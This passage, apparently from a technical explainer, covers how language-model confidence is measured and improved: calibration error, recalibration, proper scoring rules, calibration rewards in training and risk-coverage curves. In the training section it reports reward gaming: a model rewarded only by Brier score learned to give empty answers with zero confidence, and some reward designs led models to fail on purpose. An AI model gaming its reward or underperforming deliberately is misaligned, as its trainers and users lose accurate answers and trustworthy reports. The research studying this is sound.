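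If a model is perfectly calibrated, then, someone with a threshold of t can set the cutoff at t and no other cutoff would do better on average. At a threshold of 0.75, A answers nothing and scores 0, while answering everything would score −0.2. The guarantee promises only the best use of the scores A has, however uninformative they are. (When a model must choose among many labels, such as a long list of skin diseases, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration becomes computationally inefficient.)

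Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so users need to know how much miscalibration can hurt them. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) compares following a model's scores with ignoring them and acting on its overall accuracy. The U-calibration error is the most any user could lose by following the scores, with the stakes scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It is at most four times the calibration error. The worst loss among users who apply a threshold is at least half the worst loss among all users, so checking thresholds is nearly enough to measure the U-calibration error.

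B fails this test. At a threshold of 0.9, a user who knew only its overall accuracy of 0.7 would answer nothing and score 0, whereas following B's scores gives −2.0. A passes because it gives every answer the same score, its overall accuracy. A low U-calibration error means that users will do little worse by following the scores than by relying on overall accuracy alone, but the scores may still be useless for deciding which answers to withhold.

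*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure specifically for cutoffs, called the cutoff calibration error. Each range of scores has a gap, which is the difference between the number of correct answers and the total confidence in that range. The error is the largest gap over all ranges, ignoring the sign, divided by the number of questions in the whole test. For B, the range with the largest gap contains only the three wrong answers, whose confidence adds up to 2.85, so the error is 2.85/10 = 0.285. In the 100-question example, where the ECE with ten bins was zero, the cutoff error is 0.045.

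Their guarantee counts a loss of t for each wrong answer given and 1 − t for each correct answer withheld. Applying threshold t to the unadjusted scores adds at most twice the cutoff error to the loss from the best order-preserving adjustment. Dividing this bound by 1 − t converts it to utility at t, where a correct answer earns 1 point. At a threshold of 0.975, the shortfall is at most 80 times the cutoff error. Even a cutoff error of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 0.8 points per question, more than B's whole score at that threshold.

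ECE gives a stronger guarantee because it limits the shortfall against any adjustment of the scores, whether or not it preserves their order. But Rossellini and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably estimate ECE for scores that vary continuously, because the same score may never occur twice. This is much less of a problem for stated confidence, because models tend to use a few round numbers. The cutoff error can be estimated for any scores, but the proven margin is wide, about 0.22 at 95% confidence with 10,000 questions. The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, but the theorem alone is not enough to certify a model for a threshold of 0.975.

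Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, object that a comparison with order-preserving adjustments misses some kinds of miscalibration. They also prove that no measure can both protect every user who takes the probabilities at face value and reliably come out near zero when a perfectly calibrated model is tested on a large sample. To get around this, they have users round the scores before acting on them. Twice the ECE of the rounded scores then limits what a user can lose, with stakes scaled between 0 and 1. The number of rounding steps should grow with the cube root of the number of test questions, which suggests roughly ten steps for 1,000 questions. They also propose a new measure that can be estimated more precisely.

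Binning is much less of a problem if whoever acts on the scores uses the same bins as the evaluator. In the 100-question example, a clinic that rounded both 0.91 and 0.99 down to 0.9 would withhold every answer at a threshold of 0.95 and score 0. If it took the scores at face value, it would score −0.5.

### Next-word probabilities, stated confidence and subgroups

When people call a language model calibrated, they may be referring to its next-word probabilities. In a multiple-choice test, the probability that the model's next word is "B" can serve as its confidence in option B. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the calibration of this confidence for six open models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. The models' ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10 before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text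 predictor into a chat assistant, and between 0.11 and 0.42 afterwards in the usual chat format.

Stated confidence is a different matter. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage instead, the ECE was 0.17 to 0.52 before tuning and 0.41 to 0.71 after it. The untuned Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.06 by its next-word probabilities and 0.17 by its stated percentages. (These figures cover the model's confidence in all four options, so they are not comparable with an ECE for chosen answers only.)

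Next-word probabilities also become less informative when a model reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning has by then almost settled the final words. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B-Thinking got 81% of the harder set right, and the ECE of its final-answer probabilities was 0.19. This ECE equals the model's error rate, as it would if the model gave every answer, right or wrong, a probability of nearly 1. Averaging the probabilities over the whole chain of reasoning lowered the ECE to 0.14.

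Even a model with accurate confidence overall may be miscalibrated for a subgroup. Suppose it answers dosing questions with a confidence of 0.96 and is right on 99% of those about older children but only 93% of those about babies. If half the questions concern babies, it is right 96% of the time and its ECE is zero. At the paracetamol threshold of 0.95, it answers every question and averages 0.2 points, but this combines an average of 0.8 on older children with −0.4 on babies, whose parents would be better off with the leaflet. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only on average over the population, and that rules which depend on the details of the case need multicalibration, a stricter condition that requires calibration within many groups at once.

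### Recalibration

An evaluator can often correct a model's confidence without retraining it. The method is to record the model's confidence on questions with known answers and fit a function that turns each old score into a better one. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

new score = σ(a × logit(c) + b)

Here logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)), and σ converts the result back into a probability. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that only divides logit(c) by a constant. Isotonic regression fits the step function that best matches the data without ever decreasing as confidence increases.

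Isotonic regression on B's ten answers would change scores of 0.99 to 1 and scores of 0.95 to 0. B's ECE would fall to zero, and its utility at a threshold of 0.9 would rise from −2.0 to 0.7. No such remapping can help A, because its answers all have the same score and would still share one afterwards.

Shen proves the general case. If a strictly increasing function g is applied to every score, an answer's new score reaches g(τ) exactly when its old score reached τ. Every cutoff on the new scale therefore selects the same answers as some cutoff on the old one, so the available combinations of coverage and selective risk don't change, and neither does the AUROC. Recalibrating this way makes it easier to choose the right cutoff, but any wrong answer that scored above a correct one still does.

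Not every recalibration is strictly increasing. Isotonic regression has flat steps that merge scores. In Shen's experiments, it reduced the number of confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3. In the worst cases it left only one, which turns a model into A. Platt scaling preserves the order only if its slope a is positive. It was positive in all 22 of Shen's fits, but Ma and colleagues report one fit with a = −0.30, which reverses the ranking.

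The choice of method also matters for calibration. Temperature scaling can't move a score from above 0.5 to below it, so it fails on a model that is usually confident and usually wrong. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5% of the science questions right and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.262, and Platt scaling to 0.030. Platt scaling can also fail, because its curve may have the wrong shape. Rossellini and colleagues construct a case where it stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data, whereas the cutoff error of isotonic regression shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

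Recalibration can fail badly when the questions change. Ma and colleagues found that 50 examples were often enough to improve calibration greatly on questions of the same kind, but functions fitted on one set of mathematics problems did not always work on another. For Llama 3.1 8B, isotonic regression fitted on easier problems lowered the ECE on harder ones by 0.21, while a function fitted on the harder problems raised the ECE on the easier ones by 0.19. The model got 82% of the easier problems right and 35% of the harder ones, so the function fitted on the harder set probably lowered its confidence too far. A function fitted on a different model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, did more harm, raising Llama's ECE on the same easier problems by 0.46. Shen found that with cutoffs chosen on science questions, the error rate exceeded the limit on a test of common misconceptions. A clinic that recalibrates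 a model on exam questions will probably need to recalibrate it again on questions from its own patients.

### How well calibrated recent models are

Researchers knew by 2017 that neural networks tend to be overconfident, but the newest measurements of stated confidence are more varied. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability each time. Some questions were deliberately unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The paper used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, which reflects discrimination as well as calibration. Lower is better, and guessing among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

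Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103 each, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the guesser. A single human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but a newer model isn't always better calibrated. Flash-Lite did worse than models from Google's previous generation.

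Averages over a whole test are a poor guide to the confident answers that matter most in medicine. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to research answers as agents and rate their confidence in them from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6-sol rated almost all its answers at 90 or above. In the main condition, these 123 answers had a mean confidence of 98.5, but only 82.9% were correct. At the paracetamol threshold of 0.95, answers with that accuracy would average −2.4 points. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely.

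A model can also be badly wrong about its chances of success and still rank them usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, recording a probability for each before trying it. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained.

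| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine, for an ECE of 0.513. Its AUROC was 0.714, though this figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes. It solved 23.5% of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher and 7.1% of the rest. A mathematician could use these scores to decide what to try first, but not as probabilities of success. Only one problem had a stated probability of 0.90 or more, too few to estimate how often the model succeeds at that level.

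Larger models often have a lower ECE, but this needn't mean that they are better at identifying the questions they are likely to get wrong. In Shen's experiments, the median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests. Calibration improved with size because larger models were more accurate, which brought their accuracy closer to their stated confidence.

### How training changes confidence

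Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised the ECE of next-word probabilities by 13.1 percentage points on average, and that the chat format added another 2.7. They also found that stated confidence was 18 points higher on average when an answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence level is therefore an easy way to reduce overconfidence.

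How later training affects a model's confidence depends on the training method and on when the evaluator measures that confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of one Qwen2.5-7B model on the same mathematics problems. The first imitated a stronger model's correct solutions. The second learned by reinforcement from whether its final answers were right, and the third wrote its own solutions while the stronger model guided it word by word. Li and colleagues then tested whether each version's next-word probabilities, before it began to reason, distinguished the problems it would solve from those it would not.

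The original model's AUROC was 0.594. Imitation lowered it to 0.526, word-by-word guidance raised it to 0.644, and reinforcement lowered it to 0.320, so the reinforcement-trained model tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail. The pattern was different for confidence measured after the reasoning. Voting among only the most confident tenth of the reinforcement-trained model's solutions raised its accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered the imitation-trained model's accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%. Li and colleagues call all this calibration, but their tests measure how well confidence ranks problems or solutions.

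*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared training methods on Qwen3-4B. Imitation learning did better than reinforcement learning, with an AUROC of 0.879 against 0.809, and had an ECE of 0.034. The imitation data included exercises in which the model judged its own answers, which may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only because accuracy rose.

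*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model's stated confidence often still clusters on a few values even when reinforcement learning rewards accurate confidence. Fine-tuning the model on calibrated confidence before reinforcement learning spread the values out and lowered the ECE without reducing accuracy.

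## Proper scoring rules

On calibration alone, A is perfect and B is terrible, while on ranking alone B is perfect and A is useless. A scoring rule takes both into account. It gives each answer a score that depends only on the model's confidence c and on whether the answer is correct (Y = 1) or wrong (Y = 0). The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts:

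Brier score = (c − Y)²

The other common choice, log loss, is −ln c for a correct answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. Lower is better for both rules. Here are the averages over each example model's ten answers.

| Model | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| B | 0.271 | 0.906 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.587 |

C ranks first and B last under both rules. B's three wrong answers, given at a confidence of 0.95, each add 0.9025 to its Brier total, while its seven correct answers add only 0.0001 each.

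### Why the true probability scores best

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can never improve her expected score by stating a probability other than the one she believes. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability makes her expected score worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard review of the theory, uses these definitions.

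The proof for the Brier score is short. If an answer is correct with probability p and the model states c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on c, and (c − p)² is zero only when c = p. Any other confidence therefore makes the expected score worse, so the rule is strictly proper.

Some plausible rules fail this test. One is the absolute error, |c − Y|, which drops the square. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it reports 100% confidence, its expected error falls to 0.3. Tuning models on this measure would therefore train them to exaggerate their certainty.

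Leonard Savage described in 1971 how to construct proper rules in general, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version. If the score is treated as a reward, G(p) is the expected reward of a forecaster who believes the probability is p and states it. The rule is proper exactly when G is convex (it never bends downwards) and the forecaster's expected reward for stating any probability c is the height at p of a line that touches G at c. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so no other forecast has a higher expected reward than p. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p). Every other strictly convex curve gives another strictly proper rule, so an evaluator needs a criterion besides propriety to choose between them.

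### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Group the answers by stated confidence. In group k, let n_k be the number of answers, c_k the confidence and o_k the share correct. Let n be the total number of answers and o the overall accuracy. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = sum over groups of (n_k/n) × (c_k − o_k)²

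resolution = sum over groups of (n_k/n) × (o_k − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in accuracy, and uncertainty is the score of a model that always states its overall accuracy.

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.210 |
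| B | 0.271 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.271 |
| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.200 |

C's two groups are right 80% and 60% of the time, each 0.1 away from the overall 70%, so its resolution is 0.1² = 0.01, which is its whole advantage over A. B's groups are right 100% and 0% of the time, which gives it the highest resolution possible at this accuracy. B's entire Brier score comes from poor reliability, so recalibration could bring it down to zero. An evaluator who saw only the total scores would rank B last and might discard the model with the most useful scores.

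The sum is exact only if every answer in a bin has the same confidence. With wider bins, the split depends on where the evaluator sets the boundaries, as ECE does, although the Brier score itself needs no bins.

### The stakes inside a scoring rule

A proper score also has a meaning in terms of costs. Suppose somebody with threshold t uses the model's answer whenever c is above t. Charge t for each wrong answer given and 1 − t for each correct answer withheld, which is the loss that Rossellini and colleagues used for their guarantee. The model withholds a correct answer at every threshold above c, and gives a wrong one at every threshold below c. Averaging the charge evenly over all thresholds and doubling it gives

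correct answer: 2 × ∫ from c to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − c)²

wrong answer: 2 × ∫ from 0 to c of t dt = c²

This is the Brier score. If each threshold instead has the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), the result is log loss:

correct answer: ∫ from c to 1 of (1/t) dt = −ln c

wrong answer: ∫ from 0 to c of 1/(1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − c)

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a single method that covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, show that, apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the losses from such choices at different thresholds. An evaluator who chooses a scoring rule therefore also chooses, perhaps unknowingly, how much each threshold matters.

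The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so half of its weight is on thresholds below 0.5 and only a tenth is on those above 0.9. The paracetamol question had a threshold of 0.95. Log loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. For a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.99, thresholds above 0.9 contribute half of the log loss but only 17% of the Brier score.

An evaluator of high-stakes advice can put the weight where it belongs. Averaging the charge evenly over thresholds from 0.9 to 1 gives this rule:

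wrong answer: 5(c² − 0.81) if c is above 0.9, otherwise 0

correct answer: 5(1 − c)² if c is above 0.9, otherwise 0.05

A and C both score 0.035, because their stated confidence never exceeds 0.8 and they would not answer at these thresholds. B scores 0.139, about four times as bad. But if only thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 matter, B scores 0 and the others 0.021, because B would give all its correct answers and withhold all its wrong ones. A hospital therefore can't choose between B and C knowing only that its stakes are "high".

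These two rules are proper but not strictly proper. According to Gneiting and Raftery, a rule of this kind is strictly proper only if it gives some weight to every interval of thresholds. Mixing in a little of the Brier score makes both rules strictly proper, and in the rule for 0.9 to 1 it also puts C slightly ahead of A.

Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the average penalty at every threshold, in what they call a Murphy diagram, before choosing how to weight the thresholds. If one model's curve is never above another's, that model does at least as well under every proper score. C's curve is never above A's, so C does at least as well as A whatever the stakes. B's curve crosses both, so how B compares with A or C depends on the stakes.

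### What a yes-or-no decision reveals

Many tests record only whether a model answered or abstained. With a single threshold t, the expected penalty is t(1 − p) for answering and (1 − t)p for abstaining, where p is the probability that the model's answer is correct. Answering has the lower expected penalty exactly when p is above t. The penalty is therefore a proper score, because a model minimizes its expected penalty by acting on its true probability.

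The abstention score isn't strictly proper, because every stated confidence on the correct side of the threshold t earns the same expected score. At a threshold of 0.95, a model with a 96% chance of being right has the same expected score whether it states 0.96 or 1. An evaluator who sees it answer learns only that p, its probability of being right, is above 0.95. The clinic whose good pharmacist raised the threshold to 0.975 therefore can't tell whether the model should answer there. To learn more, an evaluator must ask the model for a numerical confidence or repeat the question at several thresholds.

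### Comparing models of unequal accuracy

The charge counts correct answers withheld as losses, whereas utility at t counts correct answers given as gains. The two are closely related:

average charge = (1 − t) × (accuracy − utility at t)

Accuracy here is the share of questions the model would get right if it answered all of them. For C at a threshold of 0.75, the charge is 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.15. The two measures always rank equally accurate models, such as A, B and C, the same way.

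Ehm and colleagues call the distinction between a payoff and a regret (the shortfall from a perfect decision) inessential, because the difference depends only on the outcome. This accuracy term doesn't affect comparisons between weather forecasters, who predict the same rain. Language models produce their own answers, so the event whose probability they state, "my answer is correct", differs from model to model, and the term can affect the comparison.

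A model can have a good Brier score and still be wrong most of the time. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the random guesser's Brier score of 0.1875 is better than C's 0.200, though the guesser is right only 25% of the time and C is right 70% of the time. A model that got every answer wrong with a confidence of 0 would have a perfect score but be useless.

Averaging the reward for answering instead of the penalty fixes this. Multiplying the utility at each threshold t by 1 − t, averaging evenly over thresholds and doubling the result gives accuracy minus the Brier score. C then scores 0.500, A 0.490, B 0.429 and the guesser 0.0625.

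Averaging utility at t without the factor 1 − t gives another rule, in which a correct answer scores c and a wrong one scores c + ln(1 − c), which is negative. Errors weigh more under this rule because utility subtracts the full penalty L at each threshold. C scores 0.356, A 0.339 and B 0.079. Anyone who reports "average utility" should therefore say which scale they averaged.

Some evaluators instead use a skill score, which compares a Brier score with that of a reference forecast. With each model's own accuracy as the reference, C's skill is 1 − 0.200/0.21 = 0.05 and the guesser's is 0. This removes the guesser's advantage but still gives no credit for knowing more answers. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although Murphy showed that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible in large samples.

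### Extreme confidence and free text

Log loss has no upper limit, so a single wrong answer given with certainty makes a model's average infinite, however good its other answers are. Evaluators usually avoid this by capping confidence, but the choice of cap can change how models rank. For example, a model that gets nine of ten questions right and always claims certainty has a log loss of 0.47 with a cap of 0.99, which is better than A's 0.611, but 0.69 with a cap of 0.999, which is worse.

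The infinite penalty has a logic, because people who trust a confidence of 1 would use the answer at any threshold, including those where one error outweighs a million correct answers. But no clinic faces such a threshold, and it seems better to decide on the highest plausible threshold and give no weight to any above it. This justifies the cap on grounds other than avoiding an infinite number.

The Brier score has the opposite weakness, because it barely distinguishes 0.99 from 0.999. If a model is right 99% of the time but states 0.999, its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.009², or 0.00008. Its expected log loss rises by 0.014, about 170 times as much. The overstatement matters to somebody with a threshold of 0.995 (L = 199), who would rely on those answers and lose a point per question on average. But changing the scoring rule can't make up for a lack of data. A test of 1,000 questions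 should contain about ten errors if the true rate is 0.99 and one if it is 0.999, and chance could blur that difference.

A more basic objection is that a scoring rule needs a numerical probability for each claim and a verdict on whether the claim is correct, while advice in ordinary prose gives no such probabilities. A reply to the parent might include a dose, an interval between doses and a warning sign, with "usually" attached to one of them.

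Researchers have made some progress on the first requirement. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model list several answers to one question with a confidence for each, and training reduced the ECE of these confidences from 0.532 to 0.082. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to flag doubtful steps in its mathematical solutions. They had no correctness labels for individual steps, so they relied only on whether the final answer was right. Medical prose is harder, because someone must first decide what counts as a claim, and an omission can make a reply dangerous.

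### Training on the score

A scoring rule can also serve as a reward in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned high rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its reward, and a wild guess never earns less than "I don't know".

Bani-Harouni and colleagues used log loss, with the sign reversed, as the reward. Their model, Llama 3 8B, first answered a trivia question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. They rewarded only the rating and treated the answer as fixed. Accuracy stayed at 63%, while ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859. A separate classifier that read the model's internal activations had a slightly better ECE (0.019) but a worse AUROC (0.817).

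Some of the improvement carried over to a set of multiple-choice medical questions that the model had not trained on. ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66, which is still weak ranking for a model that got only about half the questions right. The eleven-point scale is also too coarse for high stakes. With the researchers' cap of 0.999, a rating of 10 has a higher expected reward than a 9 only when the chance of being right exceeds about 0.978. A parent with a threshold of 0.95 therefore couldn't tell an answer with a 96% chance of being right from one with a 90% chance.

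Treating the answer as fixed prevents a model from earning a perfect score with useless answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score as the only reward for the whole output, including the answer. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which produced a perfect Brier score and ECE at zero accuracy.

Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for being correct:

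reward = Y − (c − Y)²

This is the same correctness-minus-Brier formula that corrects comparisons between models of unequal accuracy. If the model states its true probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward.

The same bonus isn't enough with log loss. The expected reward becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. On questions that hard, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, which is more than an honest attempt earns on average. Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next. With log loss, the model almost always gave an invalid answer and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% under the Brier version.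 On ordinary questions, the log version was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The last column of the table gives the average over six tests of other kinds.

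| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

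RLCR nearly eliminated miscalibration on the kind of question it trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. By Murphy's decomposition, most of the fall in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 comes from ending overconfidence, and much less from telling right answers from wrong ones. A model with 62.1% accuracy that stated a confidence of 0.621 every time would already score 0.235. The reward for abstaining corresponds to a single threshold of 0.5. This rule isn't strictly proper, so the poor ECE in that row is expected.

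The RLCR model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number, but the reward seems to improve calibration more than the analysis does. Without the analysis, the model's ECE rose only to 0.09. Prompting the correctness-only model to write an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On the other tests, an ECE of 0.21 is still far too high to apply a threshold of 0.95 to the raw numbers. RLCR also doesn't always rank answers best. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the separate classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.67 for RLCR.

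Wu and colleagues derived the same reward by starting from the payoff for answering or abstaining at each threshold and averaging it over all thresholds. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on mathematics and measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the model could abstain. On hard competition problems, the logarithm of this ratio rose by 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. GPT-5 is better at mathematics, so the smaller model's advantage is in choosing which answers to give, not in solving the problems.

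Later work varies this method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends RLCR to distributions over several answers. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the correct label is known, because training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum with less noise. Reinforcement learning is useful when the only feedback is whether the chosen action worked. For instance, a clinic that forwards a message to the wrong department may learn of the mistake without learning which department was right.

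*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general account of which rewards are safe. It proves that a reward never favours deliberate errors or false confidence if and only if it is a weighted average over thresholds of the payoff for answering, with no negative weights, plus a fixed bonus for being correct that may be zero. Subtracting twice the Brier score from correctness breaks this condition, and a model with less than a 50% chance of being right would do better to fail on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues observed models doing this selectively on practical datasets, which Damani and colleagues did not.

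The theorem leaves developers free to choose the weights, and the choice affects which way a model errs. Tan and colleagues found that rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less confident models. The rule at the cautious end of their range gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is the average of utility at t with every threshold weighted equally. A developer of medical advice could go further and put all the weight on thresholds above 0.9. Without a bonus for correctness, however, raising the model's chance of being right from 0.3 to 0.8 would then earn no extra reward, so training would not encourage improvement on the hardest questions.

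## Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows what share of a model's answers would be wrong if it gave only its most confident 10%, 50% or 90%. The name comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener. Scoring rules treat a model's confidence as a probability, but the curve uses only the order of the scores, so an evaluator can draw one for any confidence score, including agreement between samples.

### From ranked answers to a curve

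The evaluator has the model answer every question, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and works down the list. Let e_i be 1 if the i-th answer on the list is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the model gives only the top k of its n answers, its coverage is k/n and its selective risk is

R_k = (e_1 + e_2 + ... + e_k) / k

Plotting R_k against k/n for every k from 1 to n gives the curve.

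Ties need a rule. Model A gives all ten answers a confidence of 0.7, so sorting could put its three errors anywhere. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image classifiers, averages the risk over all possible orders of the tied answers. With that rule, the curves of the three example models pass through these points:

| Coverage | Selective risk of A | Selective risk of B | Selective risk of C |
|---|---|---|---|
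| 10% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 25.7% |
| 80% | 30% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A's curve is flat, because withholding answers at random doesn't change the share that is wrong. B's curve stays at zero until B has given all seven of its correct answers, and then climbs.

No confidence score could produce a lower curve from these ten answers. If a model is right on a share p of all questions and answers a share c of them, its accuracy on the answers it gives can't exceed p/c. At 80% coverage the limit is 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%, which B reaches. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit as a first check on systems that diagnose rare diseases. Eight small open models put the right diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, so even a perfect confidence score couldn't raise their accuracy above 46% at 10%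 coverage. A hospital that required 50% accuracy at that coverage would need a more accurate model.

### Summaries of the curve

A clinic whose pharmacists can take three questions in ten needs to know the risk at a fixed coverage of 70%. A hospital that tolerates an error rate of at most 10% needs to know the coverage at that fixed risk. B could answer 70% of the questions within that limit, and A and C could answer none. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) aims to maximize coverage at a fixed risk.

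Researchers who compare confidence scores without a particular clinic in mind usually average over the whole curve. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, proposed the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the mean height of its n points:

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_n) / n

A scores 0.300, B 0.065 and C 0.235, where lower is better. Franc and colleagues interpret the score as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen at random.

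Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero if the model makes any errors, so Geifman and colleagues subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers. The difference, called the excess AURC, is 0 for B, 0.171 for C and 0.235 for A. On a large test with error rate r, a perfect ranking has an AURC of r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). In their example, an image classifier was wrong on 29% of 10,000 pictures, and a perfect ranking of its answers has an AURC of 0.048. About 6% of the more confident half of its answers were wrong.

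Excess AURC still depends on accuracy, although the subtraction was meant to isolate ranking. If a model's confidence is uninformative, its AURC equals its error rate. On a large test, the excess is then 0.25 for a model that is wrong 30% of the time and 0.09 for one that is wrong 10% of the time, even though both rank their answers no better than chance.

When scores are tied, the AURC also depends heavily on how it is calculated. Some evaluators plot only the points that a cutoff can reach, join them with straight lines and measure the area underneath. C then has two points, and its AURC drops from 0.235 to 0.125. A has a single point with no area under it, so it gets a perfect AURC of 0 even though its scores are the least useful of the three. Stated confidence often takes only a few values, so a published AURC for it means little unless the evaluator explains how ties were handled.

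### What a point on the curve is worth

The curve lists the available combinations of coverage and risk without showing which is best. For that, an evaluator needs the threshold t. A model with coverage c and selective risk r answers a share c(1 − r) of all questions correctly and a share cr wrongly. With an error penalty of L, its utility is

c(1 − r) − L × cr = c × (1 − (1 + L)r)

Since L = t/(1 − t), 1 + L equals 1/(1 − t), so

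utility at t = coverage × (1 − selective risk / (1 − t))

Answering therefore pays only when selective risk is below 1 − t, which is 5% at the paracetamol threshold of 0.95.

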